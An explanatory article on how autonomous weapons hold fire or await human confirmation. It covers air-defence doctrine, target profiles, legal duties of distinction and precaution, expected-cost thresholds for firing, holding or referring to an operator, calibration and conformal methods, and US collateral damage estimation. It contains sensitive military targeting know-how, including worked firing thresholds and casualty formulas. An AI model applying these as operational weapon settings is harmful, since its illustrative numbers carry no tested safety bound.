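# Human confirmation requirements and automatic hold rules in autonomous weapon systems

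## How a weapon reaches the decision to fire, and where it can stop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, and many are simple. Examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, include mines, the close-in weapons that ships use against incoming missiles, the active protection systems that intercept projectiles aimed at vehicles, and some loitering munitions, which wait over an area until their sensors pick up a target. None of these has to use artificial intelligence (AI). According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons are now used where there are no civilians, typically against missiles, radars or warships, and almost all have an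 operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The ICRC also sees these limits weakening as armed forces adopt AI and swarms and widen the range of targets.

Hold rules and human confirmation can both stop an autonomous weapon from firing by mistake. Under a hold rule, the machine checks for a condition and must not fire until it changes, for example until an aircraft answers a radio query or a bus leaves the blast area. An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from the decision to fire to the effect, and confirmation is an authorised person's positive approval of a specific engagement before it happens. Both safeguards are meant to prevent wrong engagements, in which the weapon fires at a civilian, a friendly force or something else that is not a lawful, intended target, but they can also cause missed threats, in which a real attacker gets through. Governments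 publish a good deal about the orders and chains of authority involved but classify many of the software settings, so procedures are much better documented in public sources than thresholds are.

### One engagement from radar echo to assessment

The sequence is easiest to see in air defence, because the stages are distinct and much of the doctrine is public. For example, a missile battery might be guarding an air base when an unknown aircraft approaches.

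The battery's radar first registers an echo. A person or a program must judge that the echo comes from a real object before it becomes a track, a digital record that other units can share. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) divides the sensors' work further into detecting, acquiring, tracking, classifying, discriminating and identifying. The software can already impose a hold at this stage by keeping a track off the list of possible targets if the returns are intermittent or the track is too imprecise to guide a missile. An operator can also confirm that the object is real or delete it as clutter.

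The next step is identification. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that found misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted. Human operators made most of those errors.

An air-defence crew has two broad ways to identify a track. Positive identification uses physical evidence, such as a visual sighting, a characteristic radar signature or a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly transponders answer. Procedural identification uses behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to its assigned corridor, height and time counts as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. Crews can also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying in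 formation with it, which saves time but raises the risk of mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, or the reverse. The track is then labelled friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. A machine can hold fire when the label is "unknown", and a person can confirm or correct the label before anyone acts on it.

In Patriot, the American surface-to-air missile system, identification and firing can be automated separately. The crew can set identification to automatic or manual, and engagement to automatic or semi-automatic. A person may therefore decide the identification, the launch, both or neither. Automatic identification reduces the crew's workload when many aircraft are in the sky, but American doctrine acknowledges that it can lead to friendly fire and attacks on civilians, and sometimes protects an enemy that the software has labelled a friend.

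In American practice, the decision to fire involves three authorities. Identification authority covers classifying an aircraft, such as labeling it hostile. Commit authority lets a unit prepare to engage, for instance by sending up a fighter or directing a battery to track and target the aircraft. Engagement authority lets the unit shoot. The decision to shoot remains separate even when one officer holds both commit and engagement authority. A person can check the case at each stage, but only approval at the last is confirmation in the strict sense, because an operator can agree that an aircraft is hostile without agreeing to fire on it. The system can also hold automatically at the same stages, for example when a friendly aircraft crosses the missile's path.

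After launch, the crew or the software can still destroy the missile before it reaches the target, provided it accepts commands in flight. The battery then assesses whether the target is down. A crew that fires several missiles at once has no pause between them. Under a "shoot-look-shoot" method, the crew fires one, checks the result and fires again only if the threat survives. Planners value this method because it saves interceptors, but the check also gives the system a chance to hold fire or a person a chance to confirm the second launch.

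### Target profiles

A mine or a loitering munition, which has no crew to work through these stages, reduces them to a comparison between sensor data and a stored pattern. A 2019 paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, described this pattern as a target profile, the set of conditions under which the system applies force. While a gunner fires at a place and time that a person has judged to contain the target, a weapon with a target profile applies force to anything its sensors detect that fits the profile, anywhere and at any time within its area and period of operation.

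The profile is a weight for many landmines, the shape of a heat source for some anti-armour munitions, a sound for certain torpedoes, and a radar signature for some anti-missile systems. In Article 36's illustration, an anti-personnel mine fires when more than 10 kilograms press on it, and an anti-vehicle mine when more than 150 kilograms do. Both mines detect only pressure, which their designers use as a stand-in for a soldier or a tank. Wrong engagements happen when something other than an intended target fits the profile. For example, a child can weigh more than 10 kilograms, and a civilian lorry presses as hard as a military one. A narrower profile reduces these errors but makes the weapon more likely to miss a genuine target whose signature differs slightly from the profile.

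Under the most basic hold rule, a weapon does not attack a target that it cannot match to an approved signature. CNAS describes American autonomous weapons that follow this rule by comparing a possible target with a library of signatures. A match does not show whether the vehicle is still in military use or who is standing next to it, so checking those things requires further conditions or a person.

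### Confirmation, veto and prior authorisation

People can authorise force in three ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing. Under confirmation, the weapon does not fire until the operator approves. Under a veto, it fires unless a person stops it in time. Under prior authorisation, a person has already approved a whole class of engagements, so the weapon can fire without further human action.

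These arrangements correspond roughly to three common labels. In CNAS's definition, a system with a human "in the loop" performs a task and then waits for the user to act before continuing. A system with a human "on the loop" can sense, decide and act by itself while a person supervises and can abort. "Out of the loop" usually describes a weapon that nobody can stop after activation, so the only human control is prior authorisation. These labels seldom specify which step the person controls, and one system can move between them in minutes as its crew changes mode. Patriot and the American naval combat system Aegis both have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle, and both can return quickly to human control.

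Military headquarters use the same arrangements with the human crews they command. Under centralised control, a battery must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track, which is confirmation. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors the battery and steps in only when necessary, which works as a veto. American doctrine normally favours centralised control for aircraft, where the main concern is friendly fire, and decentralised control where a hostile aircraft or missile must be engaged as soon as it is in range. A third mode is called "autonomous", but the term here refers to a human crew that has lost all contact with its headquarters and continues under its existing orders.

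The type of target affects both who may approve a shot and how they approve it. In one example from American doctrine, the smallest short-range units may engage cruise missiles and drones on their own authority, and missile batteries may engage ballistic missiles, but only a sector commander or someone higher may approve shots at enemy aircraft. A ballistic missile leaves little time to decide and carries no passengers, whereas an aircraft may turn out to be friendly or civilian.

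Prior authorisation depends on limits on target type, area and time, and American weapons show how these limits interact. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, sat on a deep seabed and released a torpedo at hostile submarines. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The tight limit on target type made a long period of operation tolerable. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew towards a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch, so a longer flight meant a wider search. LOCAAS, an experimental munition for hunting mobile missile launchers, could search 62 square miles on its own. It tested successfully, but according to CNAS, defence officials never fielded it because the risk of unintended engagements grew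 with the search area and the length of the mission. A data link to an operator would have reduced this risk, but it would have added cost and a new weakness for an enemy to exploit.

Institutions disagree about how specific the approval must be. The CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each submunition selects which vehicle to attack. CNAS reports that the US Department of Defense treats such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group. The ICRC classifies sensor-fused munitions, which include the CBU-105, as autonomous weapon systems because no person chooses the individual vehicle.

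### Weapons free, tight and hold

Commanders imposed hold rules on gun and missile crews by order long before designers wrote them into software. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) lists weapons control status and fire control orders among the tools an air-defence commander uses to manage the battle. A weapons control status is an instruction that applies until someone changes it, while a fire control order directs or stops particular engagements.

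| Order | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | The crew may fire at any aircraft that it has not positively identified as friendly. |
| Weapons tight | The crew may fire only at aircraft that it has positively identified as hostile. |
| Weapons hold | The crew may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. |
| Cease fire | The crew stops firing at the target but keeps tracking it. Missiles already in flight may continue to intercept. |
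| Hold fire | In an emergency, the crew stops firing and, where technically possible, keeps missiles already in flight from reaching the target. |

All five operate within the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against what and on whose authority a force may fire. None removes the right of self-defence, which the U.S. Air Force describes as inherent in all weapon control procedures.

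Weapons free and weapons tight differ only in how the crew may treat an unidentified aircraft. Weapons free allows the crew to fire unless the aircraft is identified as friendly, while weapons tight requires the crew to identify it as hostile first. Software that prevents firing whenever identity is uncertain automates the weapons tight rule. Weapons hold is closer to a confirmation requirement, because someone must give a positive order to fire except in self-defence. The commands "cease fire" and "hold fire" sound alike but have different effects on a missile already in flight, which matters greatly if the target turns out to be an airliner.

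### The legal duties behind hold rules

Commanders devised these orders largely to protect their own aircraft. Hold rules on autonomous weapons are also meant to uphold the law of armed conflict, especially Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol also covers defensive fire, because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence".

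Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

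Article 50 requires a party to treat a person as a civilian when it is unsure of the person's status, and Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend a strike once it becomes clear that the target is unlawful or that civilians would suffer disproportionate harm.

That last duty is hard to meet when the person who launched the weapon no longer sees what it senses. In an ICRC example, an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry troops. The vehicle is a lawful target only while it is used that way, and a profile that fits it will also fit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. If no operator is watching, a hold rule may be the only thing able to suspend the strike. But the ICRC holds that such technical features do not by themselves satisfy the duty of precaution.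 People must assess every strike the weapon might make before they activate it, and they remain accountable for the result. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) found broad agreement among states that commanders may use autonomous functions to support and carry out parts of these judgements. States still dispute how far this may go, but on either view the duty belongs to people.

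The Protocol does not bind every major military power. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but have not ratified it, and India, Israel and Turkey never signed. The ICRC's study of customary law also lists distinction, proportionality and precautions, including the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The presumption of civilian status is less well established outside the Protocol, where the ICRC describes a weaker rule that requires only an assessment of whether the indications are sufficient to warrant an attack. The US Department of Defense previously denied that customary law contains such a presumption, but in 2023 it revised its law of war manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

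These duties suggest three checks a machine should make before it fires, each of which can trigger a hold. The first is for expected civilian harm, which bears on proportionality. The second is for uncertain identity, which bears on distinction and the presumption that applies in cases of doubt. The third is for out-of-distribution input, meaning sensor data unlike the data used to train or test the recognition system. Even a confident match on such data may be unreliable. After any of these checks, the machine can fire if a person has already given the necessary approval, hold and look again as new data arrive, or refer the case to a person for a decision. If it refers the case, it also needs a default rule for what to do if no answer comes.

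## Setting the threshold between firing, holding and asking a human

Designers must decide in advance how certain the machine has to be before it fires, holds or refers a case to a person. Decision theory lets them do this by assigning a penalty to each kind of mistake and to each referral. The software then estimates the probability that a target is hostile and takes the action with the lowest expected penalty. The method comes from early research on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, so that a machine could decline to read an unclear character. In 1970 he described the general trade-off, in which a machine that rejects more cases makes fewer errors on those it accepts. Statisticians now call the best way of making this trade-off Chow's rule.

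The numbers in the examples below are illustrative and do not come from any fielded weapon.

### From expected cost to two thresholds

Let p be the probability that a target is hostile, C_W the loss from a wrong engagement, C_M the loss from a missed threat and d the loss from a referral. Firing or holding correctly incurs no loss. Firing is a mistake only if the target is not hostile, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C_W. Holding is a mistake only if the target is hostile, so its expected loss is pC_M. The loss from a referral is d whether or not the target is hostile.

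Firing is therefore better than referring the decision to a person when (1 − p)C_W < d, or p > 1 − d/C_W. Holding is better than referring when pC_M < d, or p < d/C_M. The machine refers every case in between. If C_W is 100, C_M is 20 and d is 2, it fires when p is above 0.98, holds when p is below 0.10, and refers the rest.

| Probability that the target is hostile | Expected cost of firing | Expected cost of holding | Cost of referral | Cheapest action |
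|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 1 | 2 | Hold |
| 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 2 | Refer |
| 0.90 | 10 | 18 | 2 | Refer |
| 0.99 | 1 | 19.8 | 2 | Fire |

When the probability that a target is hostile is 0.90, firing has a lower expected loss than holding. The machine still refers the case to a human, because the expected loss from a one-in-ten chance of a wrong engagement is five times the loss from asking.

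Textbook versions of the rule usually give both errors the same cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of 0.2, which puts the thresholds at 0.8 and 0.2. The machine does not need an exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 are both above 0.8 and lead to the same action. In the general form given in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the machine rejects whenever the expected loss from its own answer reaches the cost of rejection.

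Referral is useful only while its penalty, d, is fairly low. In the example above, the two thresholds meet when d reaches about 16.7. Beyond that, the machine never refers a target to a human, but fires if the score is above C_W/(C_W + C_M), or 0.83, and holds if it is below. A broken data link could have the same effect if the software drops the option of referral and keeps minimising the penalty. The machine would then fire at a target scored 0.90, which it would have referred before the link broke. A designer who wants to prevent this has to program the default for a broken link separately.

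### Who chooses the costs

C_W, C_M and d are value judgements that people have to make before the battle, and only their ratios affect the thresholds. In the figures above, one wrong engagement counts as much as five missed threats or 50 referrals, and test data cannot show whether that is right. An officer defending a crowded ship might raise C_M to 200. The machine would then start referring targets at a 1% chance of being hostile, but the firing threshold would stay at 0.98 because it depends only on C_W and d.

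A single figure for C_W also lumps together very different events. Shooting down a weather balloon and shooting down a full airliner are both wrong engagements, so a realistic rule would need a separate probability and cost for each. The costs also don't determine whether an attack is legal, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply whatever numbers a designer enters, including a low cost for civilian deaths.

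The penalty for referring a case to a human, d, is the hardest to estimate, since it includes the operator's time, the delay and the chance that the operator gets the answer wrong. It can also change from minute to minute. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models that pass questions to a limited pool of experts, makes this penalty depend on how busy the experts are. The same applies to an air-defence crew in a large raid. If d rises from 2 to 10, the firing threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.90 and the holding threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.50, so the weapon fires on weaker evidence when its crew is least able to check. A commander who won't accept this can lock the firing threshold at 0.98 and let the machine hold fire in cases the crew has no time to review, but this raises the risk of missed threats.

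The formula also leaves out time. A target that scores 0.90 on one radar sweep may score 0.99 or 0.30 on the next, so holding for a few seconds may be better than firing or interrupting the crew.

### Base rates

The probability in the formula depends on how common hostile targets are as well as on how good the sensor is. Suppose a radar follows 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and the software flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the others. On average, the software will produce 9.5 true alerts and 9.9 false ones, so an alert is right only about 49% of the time. Under the costs above, the machine should always refer such an alert to a human instead of firing.

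To reach 0.98 with the same detection rate, the software could flag only about one in 5,000 harmless tracks. But if 500 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, as they might be in a mass raid, the original software would produce 475 true alerts and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be correct. Designers therefore need to estimate the base rate for the place and time of use. If they assume a raid when the sky is actually full of airliners, the software will overestimate p for every track.

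Public test sets can be a poor guide for setting the threshold. Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, tested a drone detector on a public benchmark where about 94% of colour frames and 99% of thermal frames contain a drone. A good score on that benchmark is weak evidence of how often the detector would raise a false alarm over an empty sky.

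### Combining several hold rules

A weapon may have separate hold rules for civilian harm, identity and unfamiliar data. Suppose that any one of these rules can stop an engagement, and that each wrongly stops 5% of proper engagements. If the rules are independent, about 86% of proper engagements pass all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and the weapon wrongly holds fire in the other 14%. With ten such rules, it would wrongly hold fire in about 40%.

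In return, using three rules prevents more wrong engagements. If each rule independently catches 90% of them, one in 1,000 gets past all three. Real rules are rarely independent, though. Fog can keep the camera from identifying the target and also hide people standing nearby. If the three rules always failed together, one wrong engagement in ten would get through, the same as with a single rule.

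The alternative is to combine all the evidence in one score. This usually causes fewer false holds, because strong evidence can outweigh a minor doubt, but it can also outweigh a doubt that should have been decisive. For example, a track might have prior odds of 1 to 99 of being hostile, a radar signature 200 times more likely from a hostile aircraft than from any other, and a flight path 50 times more likely. If these clues are independent, the combined odds are about 101 to 1, a probability of 0.99, and the machine fires. A friendly IFF reply that is 20 times more likely from a non-hostile aircraft cuts the probability to 0.83, and the machine refers the case to a human. But if a thermal image is then 20 times more likely from a hostile aircraft, the probability returns to 0.99 and the machine fires despite the friendly reply. Under a separate rule to hold after any friendly IFF reply,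 it would still hold. Designers may therefore want absolute rules for conditions that nothing should override, such as a protected site on a no-strike list, and a combined score for evidence that comes in degrees.

The drone detector that Suttorp and colleagues built gives each frame from its colour and thermal cameras a degree of belief that a drone is present, another that only background is present, and a remainder for uncertainty. When the cameras disagree, the software discounts both and increases the uncertainty. It reports a drone only if the combined belief in a drone is higher than the belief in background and the uncertainty is below a set threshold. Using both cameras raised the accuracy score to 0.670, from 0.604 with the thermal camera alone and 0.598 with the colour camera alone. But the discounting made no measurable difference, because the cameras almost never disagreed on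 that benchmark. The detector also doesn't refer uncertain cases to a human. When the uncertainty is too high, it reports that there is no target, which in a weapon would mean holding fire without telling the crew.

### Calibration

All of this assumes that predictions scored 0.98 are correct about 98% of the time. This match between stated probability and observed frequency is called calibration. To measure it, testers sort predictions into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

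Suttorp and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.057 for their detector, which they describe as well calibrated. That error could still matter near a firing threshold. If a weapon scored a target at 0.98 and the true probability was 0.923, the expected loss from firing would be 7.7, nearly four times the loss from asking. Good calibration also does not guarantee that scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A program that gave every track the base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for distinguishing targets from other tracks. When Suttorp and colleagues tested whether the detector's uncertainty could identify frames where it had mislocated the drone, it scored 0.626, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

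Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, but in practice they are estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimates contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best balance between mistakes and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. Another approach uses the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) explains that designers can choose the two points on this curve that give the lowest total cost. This method relies on measured error rates rather than the machine's confidence estimates, but those rates still come from a particular set of test data.

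Calibration often fails when conditions change. In a study of satellite images, *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that competing models were consistently over-confident in cloudy areas. Vehicle recognition from military radar images has a similar weakness. The standard public test is MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that two US defence research bodies released in the late 1990s. Modern networks identify about 99% of its test images correctly. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of each image and retrained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% by chance, because the backgrounds in the training and test images were so similar.

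Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicles in five kinds of scene. A network trained in two simple scenes was right 96.8% of the time on held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time in three new ones. With the surroundings removed from the images, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. Accuracy also depended on the radar's viewing angle. With the amount of training data held constant, it averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Shaya didn't measure calibration, but the network's scores could have stayed calibrated in the new scenes only if its confidence had fallen as steeply as its accuracy.

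Raising the confidence threshold does not reliably screen out unfamiliar inputs. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), a standard confidence score let through unknown aircraft types that resembled known ones even at a threshold of 0.99. Some designs therefore add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

### How much testing a threshold needs

Testers need many trials to show that an error rate is low. If the true rate of wrong engagements is q, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this probability less than 5%, which means any rate above about 3/n. If 300 trials produce no wrong engagements, they therefore show only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if no wrong engagements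 occur, and about 47,000 if one does.

The standard MSTAR test set has 3,203 images. If the images were independent, a perfect score would show only that a network's error rate was below about 1 in 1,070. Shaya points out that radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so the effective number of trials is smaller.

No armed force is likely to fire 30,000 missiles to test a hold rule, so most trials have to use simulations or recorded sensor data. The trials also have to include the cases the rule is meant to catch, such as airliners near a battle or civilian lorries on a military road. The resulting bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials and to the software version tested. If engineers retrain the recognition network, the old trials may no longer count.

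### Selective prediction and conformal prediction

In machine learning, selective prediction means letting a program answer some cases and decline the rest. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) reports a biomedical example in which a classifier made errors in 16.8% of cases when it had to answer all of them. When it referred the least reliable 34.5% to a person, the error rate on the rest fell to 6.9%, and when it referred 50%, the rate fell to 3.9%. Referring cases at random would not have reduced the error rate. In air defence, however, a referral rate of 34.5% would mean asking a person about 345 of every 1,000 tracks.

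Conformal prediction sets the cut-off with a mathematical guarantee on the error rate. The designer sets aside calibration cases with known answers, scores how unusual each looks with its correct label, and chooses an acceptable error rate. For a rate of 5% and 999 calibration cases, the cut-off is the 950th score, counting from the least unusual. When a new track arrives, the program scores each possible label and keeps those within the cut-off. The resulting set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses this type of guarantee to time safety alerts so that they miss no more than a chosen share of dangerous cases.

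If the possible labels are "hostile" and "not hostile", the prediction set can contain one, both or neither. A weapon could act when the set contains one label and refer the other cases to a human. A set with both labels means that the evidence fits either one, and an empty set means that the track looks unlike anything in the calibration data.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program with a guaranteed 5% error rate across all sets can have a higher error rate when it gives a single answer. A set with both labels is always correct and an empty set is always wrong, so the error rate for single answers is the overall error rate minus the share of empty sets, all divided by the share of single answers. For example, if the overall rate is 5%, 1% of sets are empty and 40% contain a single label, then 10% of the single answers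 are wrong. The weapon would act only on single answers, so its error rate would be twice the guaranteed rate. This formula applies when the program keeps learning the correct answers as it runs, and the paper derives adjusted versions for systems calibrated once and then deployed.

If 1% of tracks are hostile, a program that labels every track "not hostile" will be right 99% of the time but miss every attacker. Mondrian conformal prediction addresses this by calibrating hostile and non-hostile tracks separately, so each class has its own guarantee.

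Both versions assume the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that any order would be equally likely. An enemy who adopts a new drone or flies an old one differently breaks this assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested their formulas on public data about biodegradable chemicals, spam email and house prices, where nobody was trying to defeat the program in this way. Even on the chemical data, their method gave a single answer in at most about 40% of cases.

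Tests on defence data are less common and have involved easier problems than the decision to fire. In *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images*, Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) describe work at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, using satellite images that came partly from a ministry programme. They used a related method, conformal risk control, to limit the share of objects that a detector missed. They set the permitted error rate for the satellite images at 30%, 40% or 50%, which is far too high for a weapon. Both detectors, one for satellite images and one for public drone footage, gave some real objects scores close to zero, so detecting those objects would have meant accepting many false detections. The system was meant to help intelligence analysts, for whom a missed object is usually the worst error, whereas a false detection in a weapon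 could lead to a wrong engagement.

### Learning to defer

A fixed penalty for referring cases to an operator ignores differences in how well the operator can judge them. An operator may be good at recognising an airliner on a camera but no better than the software at interpreting a radar signature. Learning to defer tries to account for this by adapting the system to the person who will receive the case. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey, distinguishes it from learning to reject, which uses a preset penalty for abstaining, as Chow's rule does.

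According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), if all errors are equally harmful, the best rule is for the machine to hand over a case when the operator's chance of being right is higher than the machine's confidence in its best answer. A machine that is 90% confident should refer the case to an operator who would be right 95% of the time, but not to one who would be right 80% of the time. Each query also takes the operator's time and attention. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats this as a penalty and shows that a query is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty. In the earlier example, firing at a target scored 0.90 had an expected loss of 10. If the expected loss from the operator's mistakes is 6 and the interruption adds 2, the total is 8 and the machine should query the operator. If the expected loss from mistakes is 9,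 the total is 11 and it should not.

To learn such a rule, designers need records of how people perform on each kind of case. Real engagements are rare, so most of the records for a weapon would have to come from exercises and simulators, where operators know nobody will die.

The referral rule can change how well people perform. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three common deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, but when the methods referred about 10% of all cases, they referred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. In a weapon trained mostly on harmless aircraft, a similar pattern would send a large share of the hostile ones to a person. This could be useful, but the operator would also see a very different mix of aircraft from the mix the weapon encounters.

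The same researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth, as if a machine had referred them. Participants classified about 62% of the smooth images correctly when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when only 10% were. The pattern was similar for the other type, though overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. Research on airport screening had suggested the opposite, that people do worst on targets they seldom see. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, but this part of the analysis was exploratory. The participants were paid online volunteers who received no feedback, so the numbers cannot be applied to trained missile crews. Still, a designer who tests operators on a balanced set of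 cases may get the wrong value for d. The researchers suggest warning people that the mix of cases may be uneven, or building the expected change in human accuracy into the referral rule.

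## Holding fire when civilians may be harmed

A weapon can hold fire to protect civilians only if a person or program has forecast the harm. This forecast, made before a strike, is called a collateral damage estimate and covers harm to civilians and civilian objects. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015) sets out one method in unusual detail. It is meant for staff who plan strikes with bombs, missiles and artillery, but a designer automating the hold would need much of the same information. The next edition, 3160.01C, is classified. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, it drops the casualty cut-off value described below, so the 2015 text may differ from current practice in other ways too.

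### The American method

The analyst works through five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or the same weapon used differently, spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause? Is that harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must a higher commander make the decision?

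The analyst must confirm that someone, not necessarily the analyst, has positively identified the target. If no one has, the process stops. The analyst then outlines the target on an image, confirms that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it, and checks whether it also has a civilian use. A power station that supplies both an army base and a town, for example, would count as "dual-use" and need a full casualty estimate. Chemical plants and other sites that could release something dangerous need extra analysis.

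Next, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target. Its size depends on the collateral effects radius, which the analyst looks up in a table for the weapon. In the first three of the method's five levels, an unprotected person standing in the open beyond this radius has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. The radius also allows for errors in the weapon's guidance and in the target's coordinates. If 90% of bombs land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and 90% of targets are within 8 metres of their coordinates, the combined error is √(6² + 8²), or 10 metres.

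If the hazard area contains no civilian objects and the target raises none of the special concerns above, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise it is "high", and the analyst moves to the next level, which uses more specific information. Level 1 uses a single radius that covers almost any American conventional weapon. Level 2 assumes a precision-guided weapon, and level 3 a particular warhead and fuse. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and bases the radius on blast damage to their buildings. The hazard area tends to shrink from one level to the next, but the commander has fewer ways to carry out the strike. A low estimate at level 4 holds only for a given warhead and fuse setting, and such restrictions can make the strike more likely to fail or put the attacking force in more danger.

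Analysts can also reduce the harm by changing how the weapon arrives. A bomb with a delayed fuse buries itself before it explodes, so the ground or the target building absorbs most of the fragments. An airburst does less blast damage to nearby buildings but sprays more fragments at anyone outdoors. Most fragments fly forwards from the warhead, so a pilot can choose a heading that points them away from houses. The analyst can also move the aimpoint, or allow for a wall that would shield civilians. A machine choosing between these options would need data on where the civilians were, since an airburst may kill people in the street even if it spares those indoors.

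### From floor space to a casualty figure

If civilians are still at risk, the analyst estimates the casualties, which include the wounded, for each affected building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The population density comes from a regional table with separate figures for homes, schools, hospitals and other buildings by day, at night and during special events. The casualty factor for a building is 1 if any part of it lies within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

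Suppose a two-storey school measures 200 by 100 feet, for a total of 40,000 square feet of floor. If the outer half of the radius covers a quarter of the school, the affected area is 10,000 square feet. With an invented daytime density of 20 people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate is 10 × 20 × 0.25, or 50 casualties. At night, when the school is empty, the estimate is zero. If the inner half of the radius just touched the building, the daytime estimate would rise to about 200, so an error of a few metres can quadruple it.

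The analyst adds up the figures for all the buildings and compares the total with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a limit set for the operation. If the limit were 10, the strike in this example could go ahead only at night. If the total exceeded the limit at all times, the strike could still go ahead, but only with approval from the Secretary of Defense, the President, or someone to whom they had delegated the decision.

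The Joint Chiefs of Staff also state that the estimate should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target, and that it does not limit self-defence. Similarly, CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, presents its method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. An autonomous weapon that held fire whenever the estimate was high would follow a stricter rule than either country's planners do.

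### What a weapon could sense for itself

Some of the inputs change by the second, and a weapon with good sensors might measure them better than a planner. Others are facts about the weapon, the neighbourhood or the commander's intentions that cameras cannot observe.

| Input | Could the weapon sense it? | Source if not |
|---|---|---|
| Target's position and speed | Usually, with some error | Tracking by other units |
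| People and vehicles in the open | Often, unless trees, smoke or darkness hide them | Earlier surveillance |
| Distance to nearby buildings | Yes, with a suitable sensor or map | Recent imagery |
| Number of people indoors | Rarely | Population tables and earlier surveillance |
| Use of a building | Sometimes | No-strike list and intelligence |
| Range of blast and fragments | No | Tables based on weapons tests and computer models |
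| Military advantage and casualty limit | No | Commanders |

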